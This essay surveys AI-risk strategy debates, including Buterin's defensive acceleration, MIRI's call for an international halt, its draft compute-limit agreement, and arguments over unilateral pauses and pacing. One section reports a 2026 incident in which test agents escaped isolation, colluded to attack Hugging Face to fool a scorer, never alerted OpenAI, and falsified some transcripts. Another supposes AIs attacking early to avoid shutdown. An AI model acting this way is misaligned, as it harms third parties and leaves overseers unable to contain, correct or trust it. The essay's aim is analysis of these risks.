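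Whether the defenders can accept these odds depends on what happens after a failed attack. If the failure exposes the attacker and the defenders can shut it down, it won't get ten attempts. But a superintelligence might find one flaw that all three safeguards share, in which case the extra layers add no protection. The authors conclude that the balance between attack and defense is uncertain, and that hostile AI could threaten human existence even if researchers had solved alignment.

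### Defensive acceleration

Buterin wants to shift the balance toward defense. He proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and developed it in *d/acc* (January 2025). People would put protective technologies first and choose ones that don't give more power to a central authority. His examples include indoor air filters, wastewater monitoring, secure software and crowd-written notes that correct social media posts. He wants to keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

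Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* is his fullest account of what defensive technology could do about superintelligence. In that scenario, the AI kills most people with engineered diseases, while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are today. Buterin finds this inconsistent because the scenario also has AI curing cancer by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install lamps, filters and sensors in buildings to protect people from disease.

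He estimates that cleaner air would cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate testing and quarantine by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. These measures would not stop mosquito-sized killer drones, but he doubts that drones could win so suddenly and completely.

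Buterin also denies that attackers have a lasting advantage in computer security, though he says he is more optimistic than most experts. He argues that a superintelligent bug-finding tool will find many bugs if only the attacker has it, but that if everyone has one, developers can find the bugs before they release the software. This is his strongest argument against Yudkowsky, because people write code and can sometimes prove it correct, which leaves less room for "magic" than there is in biology or persuasion.

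Buterin thinks a high probability that an attack would partly fail could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, though he doesn't promise that humans would win. That seems right for an AI that can safely wait, but less convincing for one that fears a rival superintelligence. MIRI's supplement gives that fear as a reason for an AI to act early. Buterin adds that his defences need local authorities that the hostile AI doesn't control. The AI must also be unable to hack all the defences at once, or to persuade people that they have nothing to defend against.

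In the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, including a page on the defensive technologies that people could start working on now. Buterin had already accepted part of the difficulty in *d/acc*, where he calls one criticism from AI safety researchers the most compelling he received: if superintelligence may be only a few years away, people must slow down dangerous technology as well as speed up protective technology.

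His first remedy is legal liability, which might extend to the owners of equipment that an AI hacks to cause a catastrophe, to give them a reason to secure it. If that isn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. For example, industrial AI chips might stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit each week. Defensive acceleration, as he now presents it, therefore includes a way to pause.

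Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI don't seem to have answered d/acc directly, although Buterin thanks Soares for feedback on the 2023 essay, so their reply has to be inferred from their other texts. The reasoning of point 36 suggests that people build defences against attacks they can imagine, and a superintelligence would use one they can't. This is only partly fair to Buterin, since a good air filter removes unknown viruses as well as known ones. But the attacker could choose a weapon that doesn't travel through the air, which the filter wouldn't stop.

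They would also object that, as with the first critical try, defenders would get no second chance. Societies usually improve their defences after an attack has hurt them. In Buterin's own story of a pandemic that fizzles out in 2042, people have already practised on Covid and two later scares. Weaker AIs might, however, give defenders some practice against a superintelligence. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* treats it as plausible that some AIs will attack before they are strong enough to win, because they expect people to shut them down or replace them. Defenders would learn from those attacks, but the attackers would be much less capable than a superintelligence.

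### Attack and collusion in 2026

All the practical evidence so far comes from systems below superintelligence. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that by March 2026 Anthropic had found that its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation state. In April the company announced Project Glasswing to try to head off a cybersecurity crisis by giving defenders a head start. This supports Buterin's view that the same skill can be used for both attack and repair. The skill helped defenders in this case because the first company to develop it chose to help them, and a less careful developer, or the AI itself, might not. Defenders also have to repair every important machine, because an attacker needs only one that they have missed.

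An incident at OpenAI that July bears on whether AIs will check one another. The company was testing how well tens of thousands of agents could exploit flaws in software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the scoring program.

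These agents didn't need the elaborate bargain in point 35 to cooperate, because they all wanted a passing score. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and none did. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This suggests that AIs may not report one another unasked. It is weaker evidence about AIs that people appoint as guards, because nobody had given these agents that job.

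The agents were also far from superintelligent. They worked out within hours how to produce the answers they needed, but they spent days trying to get around another check that, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never put in place. The investigators could reconstruct much of what happened because they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

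In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents. Wijk and colleagues had so much material to investigate that they had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

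## From defensive AI to an international halt

If no AI can safely stop reckless developers, and weaker AIs can't withstand what those developers build, then governments have to stop the developers. For years MIRI did not expect governments to agree to do this. In their January 2024 strategy update, its leaders wrote that until recently they had placed much more hope in solutions that relied on aligned AI, because an international agreement was so obviously difficult.

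### The TIME essay

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Yudkowsky did not sign it, because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He wrote in TIME on 29 March that it had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the abilities of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense of "not killing literally everyone", could take at least half as long.

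Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on new large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down all the large GPU clusters and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and lower the cap over the years as training algorithms became more efficient. He would consider one exemption, for AIs trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, as long as they weren't trained on text from the internet or to the point where they could talk or plan. He would drop this exemption if it complicated matters.

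Yudkowsky's proposals for enforcement drew the sharpest objections. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement builds a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

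There are precedents for the airstrike. Israel bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007, and neither raid led to a war. But neither country had nuclear weapons, and China does. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how likely one thinks it is that everyone dies if the training continues. Yudkowsky is nearly certain of it. Someone who puts the chance at 10% could support the ban and still refuse to bomb a nuclear power to enforce it.

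### MIRI turns to governments

The January 2024 update dates MIRI's change of strategy to 2023. Its three objectives were an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, public communication in support of that, and research. MIRI expected to prioritize the first two over the third. Its leaders had grown less hopeful about a technical solution, and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected. They had also found the public more receptive than they feared, with Yudkowsky's essay becoming TIME's most visited page for a week. They still considered policy work very unlikely to save anyone, but every other plan they knew of looked worse. One colleague disagreed in a note to the update, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term.

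MIRI published a separate communications strategy later in 2024. By December, MIRI (2024) was telling its supporters that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research. Yudkowsky and Soares brought the warning to a much larger audience in September 2025 with their book, which reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list, according to MIRI (2025).

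Meanwhile, MIRI's Technical Governance Team was working out what governments would have to do. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) proposed that governments first build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development on demand. Governments would then halt that development once there was the political will, possibly for decades. Barnett and Scher compared this path with three others and rated the risks of each.

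| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project to win the race | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rival states threaten to sabotage one another's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the authors' own judgements, and for the first row they assume that the halt holds. The authors put defensive acceleration in the light regulation category and doubt that it would work, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use than to defend against.

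The off switch has attracted wider support than the halt. In *Announcing* (2026), MIRI welcomed a statement in which Anthropic supported giving the world a way to slow or temporarily halt frontier AI development. MIRI wants governments to use that option, and had just argued in The Hill that the United States should lead in coordinating a global halt.

### The draft agreement

The Technical Governance Team drafted the full text of an agreement for such a halt in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify it.

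The United States and China would lead the coalition. Its main limits concern the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

- above 10²⁴ operations, members ban training
- between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the run
- below 10²², anyone may train a model without permission.

The upper limit is strict. For comparison, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The limit is deliberately low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities.

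Owners of more than 16 H100s, or other chips of equal power, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption and whistleblowers. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, if those failed, with other means of disrupting the work. The language is milder than Yudkowsky's in TIME, but it still allows force, including against countries outside the agreement.

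The draft is also more permissive than the essay about large clusters. Yudkowsky wanted them shut down, but Scher and colleagues would let most of them keep running existing models under inspection, so that people could keep the AI they already use. They acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement would already have its chips and might build a superintelligence quickly, whereas it could need a decade or more if the coalition had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them.

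### Whether a halt only delays disaster

Point 4 of the 2022 list is that restraint only delays disaster unless hardware and software progress both stop. This seems to count against any such agreement, but Scher and colleagues largely agree with it. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. Their agreement therefore covers every country, and research as well as chips.

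Limits on chips are not enough, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train an equally capable AI. If training becomes *g* times more efficient each year, a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations has to fall to 10²⁴/*g*ᵗ after *t* years to hold the ability of the best permitted AI constant. If efficiency doubled every year, for example, the ceiling would have to fall by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, in ten years, to about 10²¹. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate of a threefold gain each year.

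The last column below shows how long 16 H100s, the largest group that anyone could keep unmonitored, would need for the largest training run that the ceiling allows after ten years. It assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training uses half of that capacity. At the original ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, they would need about four years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Ceiling after 5 years | Ceiling after 10 years | Time for 16 H100s to reach the ten-year ceiling |
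|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 4.0 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²³ | about 8 months |
| 2 times | 3.1 × 10²² | 9.8 × 10²⁰ | about 34 hours |
| 3 times | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | about 35 minutes |

In the bottom two rows, lowering the official ceiling achieves little after ten years, because anyone with a few chips in a basement could exceed it before an inspector arrived. Governments would also have to keep lowering the chip limit until it covered home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

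A long halt therefore needs something like the top row, which slows research itself. Coalition members would ban work that advances general AI but allow narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research, and governments would check on them through interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers. The ban on large training runs would also slow research, since researchers often need large experiments to test their ideas. But a single new idea can undo years of lowering the limit on training runs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone gave about two years' worth of ordinary progress.

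AI that does AI research makes this harder. The draft mostly restricts training and lets people run existing models. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can automate much of AI development, governments must also control what people use it for, which requires more intrusive inspection. Christiano describes AI development as increasingly automated, which suggests that these controls may soon be necessary, if they aren't already. Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would have worked if governments had adopted it in 2025, but said that delay could weaken it.

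### What the time is for

According to the January 2024 update, Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should not try to align a superintelligence at its present level of ability. They would rather use the halt to enhance human intelligence, perhaps by uploading minds to computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Soares sees a practical advantage in this, because officials would find it hard to judge when AI research had become safe to resume, while success at enhancing people is easier to recognise. Yudkowsky and Soares don't want the halt to be permanent, and MIRI would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

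This plan needs a very long halt. Nobody is close to uploading a human mind, and an uploaded person who thought thousands of times faster than everyone else would raise some of the same problems of trust as an AI.

The draft agreement does not depend on enhancement. Its suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include a field of alignment research that has solved problems for years, broad agreement that its methods work, and a single, internationally monitored project to build the technology. The authors think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might be too short. They would rather prepare for a long pause that leaders can end early.

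A halt of even a few years could give defenders time to catch up. Scher and colleagues argue that defensive technology is likely to fail partly because of timing: people may eventually secure every important computer system, but AIs able to attack those systems will probably arrive first. They also expect attacks that defenders can't defend against at all, and a halt would not stop those.

### Whether governments would want to slow down

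People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks this can make the situation look more hopeless than it is. He imagines two countries, where the chance of extinction is 50% if the first country wins the race, 60% if its rival wins, and 10% if neither rushes.

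The first country should race if it expects its rival to. If it expects the rival to hold back, the choice depends on how much it values a shared world. Let extinction be worth 0 to the first country, a world it dominates 1, and a world it shares *m*. Racing is then worth 0.5 and holding back 0.9*m*, so the country should hold back if its leaders think a shared world is more than about 56% as good as one they dominate.

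The result changes if leaders think AI is fairly safe. With a 10% risk from racing and 2% from holding back, *m* has to exceed about 0.92 for holding back to be the better choice, so leaders who cared much about dominance would race. Carlsmith makes the same point without the figures: an actor who doesn't believe in the danger may rush forward regardless and may not want a deal. MIRI's effort to persuade politicians therefore matters as much as its inspection rules, because inspections can convince a government that its rival has stopped but not that stopping is worthwhile.

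Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports building the ability to slow AI down and thinks even temporary restraint could help a great deal. He is less sure about particular international schemes. Governments that enforce a halt may concentrate dangerous power over AI in a few hands or lose ground to authoritarian states. A system that lets safety research continue and approves further progress would be harder to design than a halt, because its inspectors would probably need access to secrets that countries don't want to share.

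Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could misuse the tracking of chips and researchers. They reply that an aligned superintelligence built on the present course might give one to ten people unrivalled power. This reply is strong if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, governments would gain surveillance powers long before the danger those powers were meant to prevent.

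### Racing ahead to use the lead

In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) asks what careful AI companies should do if a halt never comes. He prefers a global pause, which he calls "plan A". In "plan C", the companies that take alignment seriously stay ahead of those that don't. When they are close to superintelligence, they agree to pause for as long as their joint lead lasts, which might be two months or six. They use the time to work on alignment with the help of very advanced AIs, then release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned just before their rivals catch up.

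Alexander uses "SURA", short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", for the view that careful companies, their employees and even whole countries should stop now, whether or not anyone follows. He objects that this gives up plan C for little or no improvement in the chance of plan A. If only the careful companies stop, the careless ones will build superintelligence first.

Plan C depends on whether alignment that developers achieve just below the dangerous level still holds above it, and the companies would have only months to find out. Their superintelligence would then have to stop the careless company a few weeks behind, or defend the world against whatever that company built.

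MIRI answered the central step in its draft agreement, published a year before Alexander's essay. It accepts that automating alignment research with AIs might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today. But it calls this an irresponsible gamble, because early AIs may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and AIs able to solve it are more dangerous to build. Carlsmith adds that if everyone races to gain a lead they can use to work on safety, nobody may gain much of one. Even so, he rejects the conclusion that safety researchers should give up technical work and campaign only for restraint.

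In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of the pause. Irving proposes that a leading company stop its work on more capable models, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume training if others do not follow. This makes Alexander's objection much weaker, since the company would not leave the race for good. The pause would still use up part of the company's lead, and a company two months ahead can't wait long for its rivals to respond. Irving also admits that the evidence of whether rivals have responded would be ambiguous, and that companies are not used to acting on such evidence.

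Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects to plan C on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, he argues that it amounts in practice to the cruder call for "the good guys" to build powerful AI before the bad guys do. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Plan C does badly on this test because several companies, each convinced that it is the responsible one, would produce the race they all fear. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's reply that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. Alexander accepts that the companies might fail to agree on a pause.

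Buterin does not solve the problem that careless companies might continue alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks Alexander's best point is that a global pause probably won't happen, so many of the futures in which people survive may depend on something like plan C. He denies that calls to stop do much harm to that plan, and expects that reasonable ones might even help. Staff who resign in protest can alert politicians to the danger and may push the companies that remain to be more careful.

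### Slowing down without stopping

By the end of November 2026, leading AI companies were themselves discussing ways to slow down. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours pacing AI development but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland and his colleagues disagree. They think making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would require an international deal.

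In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists a speed limit among the principles Amodei proposes for AI legislation. The limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build ever more capable successors. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

MIRI wants governments to stop development before AI can automate AI research, and to keep it stopped until alignment is solved. Pacing would let laboratories keep making AI more capable, but more slowly. To take each step safely, they would need evidence from the weaker system that their safeguards would hold for the stronger one. Yudkowsky thinks they cannot get that evidence before the first critical try.

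Any agreement to slow down also needs a way to measure progress. A limit on measured ability, unlike a ceiling on computing power, would not need to be lowered when algorithms improved. But if the measure didn't track what makes AI dangerous, laboratories could build more dangerous AIs while staying within the limit.
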